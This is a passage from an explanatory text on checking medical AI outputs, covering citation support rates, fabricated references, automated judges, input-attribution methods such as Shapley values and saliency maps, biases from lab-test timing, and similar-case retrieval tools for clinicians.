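On one of ALCE's three question sets, a 2023 version of ChatGPT that received five passages per question had a citation recall of 73.6 per cent and a precision of 72.5 per cent. On a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time. Designers can also trade one measure for the other. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1 when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 both wrote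 the answers and supplied the citations. When a much smaller model trained for citation supplied the citations for the same answers, recall fell to 54.8 and precision rose to 65.9.

### Automated judges

A careful reader may need several minutes to check one citation, so large evaluations use software. Gao and colleagues used an entailment model, which is trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first implies the second. Evaluators can instead give a general language model the statement and the passages and ask whether the passages support the statement. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5 in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*. They required the model to return a verbatim quotation and a one-sentence reason with each verdict so that a person could check its work.

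Comparing embeddings is not an adequate substitute for using a judge, though it takes much less computation. Liang and colleagues measured the similarity between models' explanations about clinical trial reports and passages from those reports. The median similarity was 0.49 for explanations that the judge found supported and 0.46 for the rest, so no cut-off would separate the two groups well.

To validate a judge, researchers give the same pairs of statements and sources to experts and count how often the verdicts match. Gao and colleagues' judge matched people on 85.1 per cent of decisions about recall and 77.6 per cent of decisions about precision. Such percentages can flatter a judge. If 80 per cent of the statements in a test have support, a program that always answers "supported" will match the experts 80 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

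κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each side gives each verdict. For the program that always answers "supported", both are 0.8, so kappa is 0.

Another common way to assess a model is to compare its agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article about an evaluation of medical citations, reports that the language model used as a judge agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed among themselves. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the model is the better judge. Suppose three doctors and a model each judge about 90 per cent of claim-source pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two doctors will agree on 82 per cent of pairs, but the model will agree with the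 majority of the three on about 88 per cent, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes.

A judge's mistakes matter more as systems improve. Suppose a system's sources support 95 of every 100 statements, and a judge correctly classifies 90 per cent of the supported statements and 80 per cent of the unsupported ones. The judge will flag about 14 statements, about 10 of them wrongly, and will miss one of the five unsupported statements. The measured support rate will be about 86 per cent instead of 95. A developer who relied on those results would spend most of the repair effort on statements that were already supported.

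Overall agreement rates also don't show which errors a judge misses. The errors that matter most in medicine are often small differences in the text. A passage about adults and a statement about children may differ by one word, and a dose of 0.5 mg and one of 5 mg by a decimal point. The text the judge receives may also lack the information needed to decide, such as the date of a withdrawn protocol. ALCE's passages are only 100 words long, and a trial report may give its patients' ages pages away from its results, so a passage with the results may leave out the ages.

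A panel of clinicians found a real error of this type. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked five AI systems about surgery for hypospadias, a condition in which a boy is born with the urethral opening in the wrong place. OpenEvidence, the medical search tool described earlier, gave a reoperation rate of 51.8 per cent. The figure came from complex repeat operations, but the answer didn't warn that it might not apply to other patients. A judge that checked only whether the number matched the source would approve the answer.

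Hospital staff can measure this weakness by taking statements that experts have confirmed, changing the dose, population or date in some of them, and counting how many changes the judge catches. They should report the result for each type of change separately, because a judge that catches nearly every altered dose could still miss most altered populations.

### How often sources support medical statements

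The largest test of medical citations described here used SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline that Wu, Wu and colleagues present in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (*Nature Communications*, April 2025). It generates medical questions, collects each model's answer and sources, splits the answer into statements, and checks the statements against the sources. The researchers ran it on seven models with 800 questions representing common medical queries, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors also assessed the results independently.

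Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support, and some sources contradicted the answers that cited them. Even with web search, about 30 per cent of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

These last two figures measure different things. If each statement independently had a 70 per cent chance of being supported, only 17 per cent of answers with five statements would be fully supported, yet more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. Unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. A reader who finds that one citation supports its statement therefore has some evidence that the rest of the answer is supported, but not enough to skip checking the statement they will rely on.

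SourceCheckup's models are now old. A later test covers both GPT-4o and its successor. In the second half of 2025, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, put 100 false or disputed claims to four assistants with web search, 20 of them about health. Software split the answers into factual units, made each one self-contained, and picked out the five most relevant pieces of the cited pages, which a language model then judged. These are the shares of units that had support:

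| Assistant | All topics | Health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 86.3% |
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 77.3% |

In Vykopal and colleagues' test, GPT-5 left 14 per cent of its health statements unsupported, less than two points better than GPT-4o, at about 15 per cent. In SourceCheckup, GPT-4o had left 30 per cent of its medical statements unsupported. Most of the gap between that figure and GPT-5's therefore comes from the change of test, or perhaps from changes to GPT-4o's search between the two studies. Vykopal and colleagues' test was easier in at least one respect, because it compared any part of an answer that had no citation with all the sources in the conversation. The topics probably helped too, since fact-checkers had already published articles on the claims tested and the assistants often cited such articles.

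In a study that appeared in September 2026, Liang and colleagues gave three models a harder task. The models read the reports of 97 clinical trials and assessed each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. For each answer, a keyword search picked five passages from the report, and the GPT-5 judge decided whether they supported the answer and its explanation. It found support for between 60 and 65 per cent of each model's answers, including GPT-5's own.

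The models were right far more often than the judge found support for their answers. With the ratings reduced to two categories, GPT-5's overall conclusions matched the human reviewers' in every case, yet the judge found support for only about 63 per cent of them. The method may explain some of the gap. The support rate rose as the judge received more passages, so some supporting text was probably in the reports but not in the search results. Some risk-of-bias answers also depend on what a report omits, such as how the researchers concealed the treatment allocation, and no quoted passage can prove an omission. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, it classified many more answers as out of scope.

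None of these tests covers a model newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. The results show that a support rate means little without the details of the test. A buyer comparing two products needs results for both on the same questions, with the same judge and the same rule for uncited statements.

### Fabricated references and wrong details

To test whether a source supports a claim, the tester must be able to open the source. A *fabricated* reference names a work that doesn't exist. A reference with *wrong details* names a real work but gives the wrong title, authors, page numbers or identifier. A separate problem is a real, correctly described source that doesn't support the claim. Published error rates often combine these problems.

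The only way to tell these cases apart is to open the source. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, two reviewers sorted each citation into one of four groups. One group was for links that led to a different page from the named source, but one that still contained the information. A program that checks only whether the named source exists would reject such a citation, even though a patient who followed the link would find the claim confirmed.

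Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, measured the first two problems. Five medical students turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and each student put all of them to ChatGPT-5 and asked for references. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references:

| Result | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All seven details correct | 1,350 | 49.34% |
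| Real work, at least one detail wrong or missing | 1,191 | 43.53% |
| Fabricated | 195 | 7.13% |

The most common error was in the PubMed identifier, the number that locates an article in the main index of medical research. It affected 37 per cent of references. Some identifiers were off by a digit or led to a different article. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a completely correct reference list.

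These rates are rough. One student graded each answer, and nobody repeated the check. A small typing error counted as much as an invented author, and a real study missing from PubMed counted as fabricated. ChatGPT could search the web, but the researchers didn't record when it did. They also didn't check whether the cited sources supported the claims, and they describe 49.34 per cent as an upper limit on the reliability of the citations. That limit is too strict for a reader who can still find an article when its page numbers are wrong, but sensible for software that looks articles up by identifier.

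An earlier study of ChatGPT-4o mini found that 7.9 per cent of references were fabricated, and studies of older models reported between 18 and 39.6 per cent. Bernstein and colleagues warn against treating the small difference between their own figure and 7.9 per cent as progress, because the questions and settings differed.

Kang and colleagues' comparison of answers about hypospadias shows that systems can vary greatly and that genuine references guarantee little. In April 2025 they put ten questions to the free versions of five systems. Two reviewers checked every reference, and eight clinicians looked for dangerous advice without knowing which system had written each answer.

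| System | References | Verifiable | Fabricated | Severe safety flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Most of the remaining references named a guideline but not its edition or section. Gemini avoided fabrication largely by being this vague, which left readers little they could check.

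OpenEvidence had the only perfect reference list and the most severe flags. One of its answers recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for a mild form of the condition, although European guidelines reserve that treatment for certain other cases. The five flags came from only three answers, and ten questions are too few to rank the products on safety, but the results show that a system can cite only real articles and still give dangerous advice. The study didn't check whether those articles supported the advice, so the fault could be in how the system read them or in which ones it chose.

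Correct answers can come with bad references too. Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 a 331-question exam for trainee gum specialists and asked for a citation with each answer. They found no significant link between a valid citation and a correct answer, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. When GPT-5 answered the questions one at a time, the odds of a correct answer with a valid citation could have been anywhere from about a third to nearly five times the odds without one. One evaluator graded the citations, and the lowest grade combined fabricated sources with real but unrelated ones, so the study's error rates can't be compared with Bernstein and colleagues' 7 per cent.

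Searching for a reference may also become a less reliable way to check that it exists. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023, found invented references in the peer-reviewed literature and a rising rate of fabrication. If a genuine paper cites an invented article, that article can turn up in a search and look real, so the checker needs to find the article itself, not just a mention of it.

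### Support, truth and use

A statement can pass the support test and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the truth of the source to other checks, so "The patient's potassium was 5.2" would meet their standard for the man in Verona, even though his first sample was faulty. Cited documents can also be unreliable. Vykopal and colleagues counted about 130 disinformation sources among the assistants' citations on the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. An accurate summary of such a page would be fully supported. When the researchers counted only sources with a good credibility rating, the share of supported units for GPT-5 fell from 84.5 to 75.5 per cent. Even when a medical source is credible, the strength of its evidence needs a separate check.

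The test also can't show whether the model used the source, because a citation added after the answer was written can pass it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer with no documents in its input, then had a separate program search Wikipedia and attach the best-matching passage to each statement. The passages fully supported 26.7 per cent of the statements.

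## Showing the readings behind a prediction

The test of support in the last section compares the wording of a claim with the wording of its source, so it cannot be used on sensor readings, which have no wording. Nobody can tell just from a lactate result of 4 mmol/L whether it supports a predicted 55 per cent risk that a patient will deteriorate. The model may also use hundreds of readings when the screen has room for only a few, so somebody has to decide how the system will choose which ones to show.

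### Trends, windows and rankings

The simplest way to choose which readings to show is to fix the list in advance. Designers can decide that advice about spironolactone always appears with the latest potassium value, and add a rule that shows any reading outside its normal range. Showing the trend also helps, because a heart rate of 95 is unremarkable if it has been 95 all day but worrying if it was 60 an hour ago. A list like this gives a doctor evidence about the patient, but it doesn't show what drove the prediction, because the designers chose the readings without analysing the model.

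For long recordings and images, the system can use the model to choose which parts to show. Software can cut a heart trace or a video into short windows, have the model score each one, and highlight those with the highest scores. For an image, the software can cover one patch at a time and record how far the model's output falls.

The third approach, input attribution, scores how much each input contributed to one output. The screen then lists the inputs in order of score.

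*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents AICare, which predicts the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. The screen shows the predicted risk at each visit as a curve, with a ranked list of the patient's readings. Clicking on a reading adds its history to the curve. The ranking uses the model's attention weights, which are numbers calculated for each patient that set how much each input counts at one stage of the calculation. Later stages can amplify or cancel an input, so changing a reading with a large weight may not change the predicted risk.

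AICare's model also needs a value for every input at every visit. When a test result is missing, the software carries the last result forward or uses the median, and one obstetrician in the study was sceptical of this. Any display built on such data should mark the filled-in values, because a three-month-old albumin result may otherwise look current.

### Video windows in cerebral palsy screening

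In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) describe a system that highlights time windows. For 18 months they followed a Norwegian team whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The model was built from 557 videos. Specialists usually can't diagnose the disorder confidently until a child is between one and two years old, and they rely heavily on trained visual judgment.

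The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations such as input attributions. When asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they wanted, so the developers showed them only the prediction and waited for questions. For the second infant, the model gave a risk of 1 per cent. A specialist who had noticed some slightly worrying signs asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

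The developers later watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant by replaying a ten-second snippet until all three saw the same signs. This gave the developers the idea of pointing clinicians to the higher-risk parts of a video. They built a graph of the model's prediction for each five-second window, and the clinicians used it from the third infant onwards.

That infant's overall risk was 8 per cent, but the last few windows were above the model's cut-off of 35 per cent. The clinicians replayed the end of the video and noticed a clenched fist and the position of a foot. They said a clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. The main disagreement was over the eighth infant, for whom the model gave a risk of 76 per cent and the clinicians thought the risk was low. The specialist watched the video again and formally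 assessed the infant's movements, with poor results. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to watch the child more closely.

The graph shows when the model's score rose, but not what in the picture raised it. The clinicians found a fist in the high-scoring windows, but the model may have responded to something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians project their own reasoning onto the model and then trust it too much.

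The study covers nine infants and three clinicians, and it doesn't report whether the eighth infant developed cerebral palsy. For ethical reasons, the clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment. Two participants co-wrote the paper, and one of them may profit if the system is sold. The study is good evidence that these clinicians preferred a window they could check to a technical explanation, but weak evidence that the graph improves diagnosis.

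### Dividing a risk among the readings

Windows suit a recording that a person can replay. For a model that combines separate measurements, a common way to score each one's contribution is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk.

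Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The second bracket is the change in the output when input *i* is added to the known inputs in *S*. The first bracket is a weight that makes the total equal to the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

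Suppose a model's baseline risk is 0.05. With a raised breathing rate alone the risk is 0.15, with raised lactate alone it is 0.25, and with both it is 0.55. Two inputs can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Added by breathing rate | Added by lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate first | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 |
| Lactate first | 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

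The shares are 0.20 for breathing rate and 0.30 for lactate. Together they make 0.50, exactly the rise from 0.05 to 0.55.

Showing these shares as two bars hides how much of the rise depends on both readings together. Separately, the two readings would add 0.10 and 0.20. The other 0.20 of the rise appears only when both are raised, and the method splits it equally between them. If the breathing rate were normal, the model's output would fall by 0.30, from 0.55 to 0.25, but a doctor could easily take the bar for breathing rate to mean that the risk would fall by 0.20. The fall of 0.30 describes only the model. Slowing the patient's breathing with a sedative would change the reading without treating the illness, and could do harm.

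The exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations and forty have about a trillion, so programs estimate the shares instead. KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of combinations. A related method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

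### Gradients and saliency maps

An image may have a million pixels, so even estimates of this kind take a lot of computation. Gradient methods take much less. The gradient of an output lists how fast it changes with respect to each input, and software can calculate the whole list in one backward pass through a neural network. A saliency map colours each pixel according to its gradient or a score derived from it.

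The same two readings can show how this works. Let *b* and *l* stand for breathing rate and lactate, each on a scale from 0 for normal to 1 for this patient's value. The simplest formula that reproduces the four risks is

*f* = 0.05 + 0.10*b* + 0.20*l* + 0.20*bl*

The gradient for breathing rate is 0.10 + 0.20*l*, and for lactate it is 0.20 + 0.20*b*. For this patient, *b* and *l* are both 1, so the gradients are 0.30 and 0.40. Some methods multiply each gradient by its input, which gives the same scores here because both inputs are 1. The two scores add up to 0.70, more than the total rise of 0.50, because each includes the full joint effect.

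Gradients can also understate a reading's influence. In the logistic regression described earlier, the gradient for an input is its weight multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability. This multiplier falls from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. A decisive reading can have a tiny gradient because the predicted probability is already close to 1 and can barely rise further.

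Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, *b* and *l* rise with it from 0, their normal value, to 1. The score for breathing rate is the integral of 0.10 + 0.20α, which is 0.20, and the score for lactate is the integral of 0.20 + 0.20α, which is 0.30. These scores match the Shapley values because the joint effect in this formula is a simple product, but the two methods can differ with more complicated models.

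Two other variants are common for images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps, which removes some of the speckle. Grad-CAM takes gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels, so it highlights broad regions.

### Compared with what?

Both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients depend on a baseline, which in the example was a patient with normal breathing and normal lactate. A designer in intensive care might prefer to compare the patient with a typical patient on that ward, whose lactate is equally high. The baseline risk is then 0.25. Lactate gets a share of 0, because it doesn't differ from the baseline, and breathing rate gets the remaining 0.30. Lactate has moved from the top of the list to the bottom, although the patient, the model and the prediction are the same.

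Programmers often use a black picture as the baseline for images, so Integrated Gradients gives any pixel that is already black a score of exactly 0. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where a dark area can be the air around a collapsed lung. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind relies on a choice like this, and that anyone who reports attributions should state it. A hospital screen could show the choice in a few words, such as "compared with a healthy adult".

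Correlated inputs cause another problem. Suppose a jet engine has two probes that measure the same exhaust temperature and always agree, but a model that predicts failure uses only probe A. The model's average output is 0.02, and today its output is 0.22 because the exhaust is hot.

One way to calculate *v*(*S*) is to replace the unknown inputs with values from other engines, whether or not the combination could occur. Probe A then gets the whole 0.20 and probe B gets 0. The other way is to take the model's average prediction given the known readings. A hot reading from probe B implies a hot reading from probe A, so each probe gets 0.10, although the model never uses probe B. Sarpong and Commey call these the marginal and conditional value functions, and note that they agree in general only if the inputs are independent.

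An engineer debugging the model needs the marginal answer, because it shows which wire to check. But calculating it means running the model with one probe reading hot and the other cold, a combination that may be unlike anything in its training data. A mechanic who wants to know whether the engine is hot has good reason to look at both probes, whichever one the model uses.

### The wrong engine at Kegworth

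People also diagnose machines by changing one input and watching the result, and this can fail for the same reason. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 as it climbed after take-off from London. The crew felt the aircraft shudder, smelt smoke, and concluded that the right engine was at fault. They disengaged the automatic throttle and cut back the right engine. The smell and the shuddering eased, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. But disengaging the automatic throttle had also reduced the fuel going to the damaged left engine. The crew shut down the healthy engine, the left one failed during the approach, and 47 people died when the aircraft crashed near Kegworth.

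The sensors had detected the fault. The flight recorder showed severe vibration in the left engine, an unsteady fan speed, a rise in exhaust temperature, and a low and fluctuating fuel flow. The cockpit had a vibration gauge for each engine, but the gauges were small and had no warning signal. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch recommended a modification that would draw the crew's attention to a gauge when it reached its maximum.

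Software that diagnoses engine faults has to handle the same kind of evidence as this diagnosis, which was made without AI. It needs to show the abnormal reading at the top of the display. It also needs to account for controls that change several readings at once, because otherwise the wrong cause can appear to pass a test.

### When the methods disagree

The invented patient has already received several different scores. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often this happens in practice by applying six methods to the same predictions: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The data included criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs.

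One of their measures is the share of inputs that two methods both place in their top *k*. For the criminal records, which have seven inputs, they set *k* to 5. Any two sets of five drawn from seven inputs share at least three, so this score can't fall below 0.6, and a fairly high score may mean little. Stricter measures showed more disagreement. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants.

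The methods disagreed more on text, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in each article. For photographs, agreement depended on how the methods divided the image. Rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between explanation methods at work. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

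Some of these disagreements don't need to be resolved, because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a small change from the patient's present state, while a Shapley value describes the effect of the whole difference from a baseline. If a screen labels either one "importance", the doctor has to guess what it measures. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would make displays more consistent, but methods that agree can still mislead the user about the model.

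### Maps that ignore the model

A saliency map that outlines a tumour looks convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains its learned behaviour should change. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels but could only guess on new images.

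The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero.

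The outline remains because Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so the shape of the picture appears regardless of the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training, produced pictures much like some saliency maps. A neat outline around a tumour is therefore weak evidence that the model used the tumour in its prediction.

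Later work changed the methods and found limits to the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the gradient-times-input method so that the outline disappeared when the weights were random. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that in the original experiments, some numerical measures detected changes in maps that looked the same to the eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the weight test to networks that locate objects in images. Among several detectors tested with the same saliency method, it singles out one that failed, which suggests that the result can depend on the network as well as the method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the weight test, but as a complementary check because of its known shortcomings.

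The test remains useful for rejecting a method on a particular model. If the map hardly changes when the weights are randomized, the map can't help an engineer find out what the network learned. Passing the test proves much less, since even a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because the dots would change with the weights.

### When ordering the test is the signal

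Even an accurate attribution can mislead if the input contains more information than its label suggests. A laboratory result in a patient's record also shows that someone ordered the test, and when. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 common tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each test, they examined how well the result and the circumstances of the order predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later.

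For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test was ordered was linked to survival after the researchers allowed for age, sex and race. They then compared how well a test's value and its timing predicted survival, with timing including the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. Timing predicted survival better than the value did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped.

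Patients with a *normal* white blood cell count at 4 am were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Of those with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4 per cent survived, compared with 93.0 per cent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4 per cent of those with an abnormally high one. The hour of the test doesn't affect the patient, but it reflects how worried the staff were, because doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who are well.

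For 22 tests, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, having the test was linked to better survival. Researchers have also mistaken effects of hospital routine for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that turned out to come at least partly from sampling the sickest patients more often.

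Suppose a screen shows a high risk of death next to "white cell count 7.2, normal, 4 am", and the attribution method assigns the count a large share of the prediction. A doctor would reasonably ask how a normal count could raise the risk, and may decide that the model is broken or invent a biological reason. The model may have learned that blood tests at that hour are associated with severe illness. In that case, the prediction partly reflects the staff's worry about the patient, and a doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion counts that worry twice.

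A model may still be able to tell that a test was ordered even if the time of the test is left out of its inputs. If software fills every missing count with the median, a model can learn that any other value means somebody ordered the test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that its model, which fills in missing results, still has partial access to information about measurement patterns, and it measures how much that information contributes. Designers can show the order and its timing on their own lines of the display. To find out what the model relies on, they can shuffle the values among patients while keeping the times in place. If the predictions are nearly as accurate as before, the values were adding little.

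Agniel and colleagues used records from 2001 to 2006 and examined one kind of test at a time, so their figures don't show how far a modern model with dozens of inputs depends on timing. Their finding is still a good reason to check a model for this dependence, especially before a hospital changes its testing routine. If a ward starts measuring lactate in every patient, rather than when someone is worried, a model that learned the old pattern will overestimate the risk.

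### Testing a display with 16 clinicians

Zhu and colleagues tested AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, from medical students to chief physicians. Each judged the risk for five real, anonymised patients using AICare and for five others using a static summary of their records. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong.

| Measure | Clinicians | Without AICare | With AICare | *p* |
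|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Correct risk category | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Seconds per patient | 12 | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if AICare had no effect. The clinicians found the work easier and felt surer of their answers, but their added confidence is a reason for caution because the study can't show that they were right more often. Eight clinicians at one hospital each judged five patients in each condition, so the ten-point gain in accuracy is 29 correct judgements out of 40 instead of 25. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 to 20 correct out of 25, while the three juniors fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. With so few people, either change could easily be due to chance.

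In screen recordings of 12 participants, only three of them juniors, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve and compared past trends with current values more often than juniors did. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as seniors testing the model's logic while juniors used the display to organise their analysis.

In interviews, clinicians said they compared the ranked readings with what they knew of the disease. One said the weight given to sodium and parathyroid hormone had "opened up my thinking". A chief physician distrusted the system because it ranked cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, higher than she thought the case justified. Another objected when the language model's written summary flagged a digestive disease that the patient's record coded as absent.

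The last of these objections was about a clear contradiction between the summary and the record. The other two were about whether the ranking was medically plausible, not whether it reflected what the model relied on. The listed readings could be medically sensible even if the prediction depended mostly on when staff had ordered the tests. Zhu and colleagues plan to let clinicians change a laboratory value and see how the predicted risk changes, so they could test directly how much the model depends on that value.

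## Showing similar cases and training examples

The clinicians who tested AICare judged its ranked readings by what they knew of each disease. Doctors also compare a patient with earlier patients, and some systems support this by showing a few past cases under a label such as "cases like this one". These may be the cases in a database that are closest to the present one by some measure of similarity, prototypes that the model stores and compares with every new input, or training examples that, according to some calculation, influenced the output. A close case may have had no part in the output, and an influential training example may look nothing like the patient.

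### Finding the nearest cases

To set up a nearest-neighbour search, a designer decides how to represent each case, either as a list of measurements or as an embedding. The software then calculates the distance from the new case to every stored case, sorts the stored cases by distance, and displays the closest few with their outcomes. The usual distance between a new case *x* and a stored case *y* is

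*d* = √ Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all the measurements.

Suppose a 70-year-old on spironolactone has a kidney filtration rate of 40 mL/min and a potassium of 5.4 mmol/L, and the doctor wants to know whether it is safe to continue the drug. The invented database holds four earlier patients who continued it:

| Patient | Age | Filtration rate | Potassium | Raw distance | Scaled distance | Potassium above 6.0 within a week |
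|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 42 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.76 | No |
| B | 69 | 44 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.51 | No |
| C | 60 | 36 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 0.70 | Yes |
| D | 78 | 50 | 5.3 | 12.8 | 0.77 | Yes |

If the software used the raw distance, a screen with room for two cases would show A and B, and the doctor would conclude that the drug is safe. The scaled distance first divides each difference by the typical spread of that measurement, here 15 years, 20 mL/min and 0.4 mmol/L. It puts C and D first, and they suggest that the drug is unsafe.

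Potassium barely affects the raw distance because its values are small numbers. If the laboratory recorded potassium in milligrams per litre (1 mmol is about 39 mg), C and D would come first even without scaling, although the patients would be the same. Scaling removes this dependence on units, but it treats a 15-year age difference as equal to a potassium difference of 0.4 mmol/L, which a doctor might not accept.

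Searches for similar images usually compare embeddings, which makes the measure of similarity harder to inspect. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a Google prototype for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope. A general-purpose neural network converts each tissue image into an embedding of 128 numbers, and the screen shows about 15 of the images with the nearest embeddings, along with their diagnoses.

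The pathologists who helped design SMILY wanted to control what counted as similar, because the relevant features change from case to case and even during one diagnosis. The designers therefore let them crop the image to a single gland, or pick good results and search again from the average of their embeddings. Sliders let them ask for more or less of a feature such as fused glands. Each slider moves the search point along a direction in the embedding space that a simple classifier has learned by separating images with the feature from images without it. The sliders usually worked, but the highest setting for fused glands also returned some harmless tissue with small dots that looked similar.

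### Trials with pathologists and radiologists

Cai and colleagues asked 12 pathologists to assess prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. Each used SMILY for three images and an ordinary list of similar images for three others. The participants rated the examples found with SMILY more useful (4.7 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and considered SMILY more capable (6.0 against 4.7). Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, though they note that detecting a small one would take a full clinical trial. Both SMILY and the ordinary list displayed similar cases, so we can't tell from this study whether showing such cases is better than showing none.

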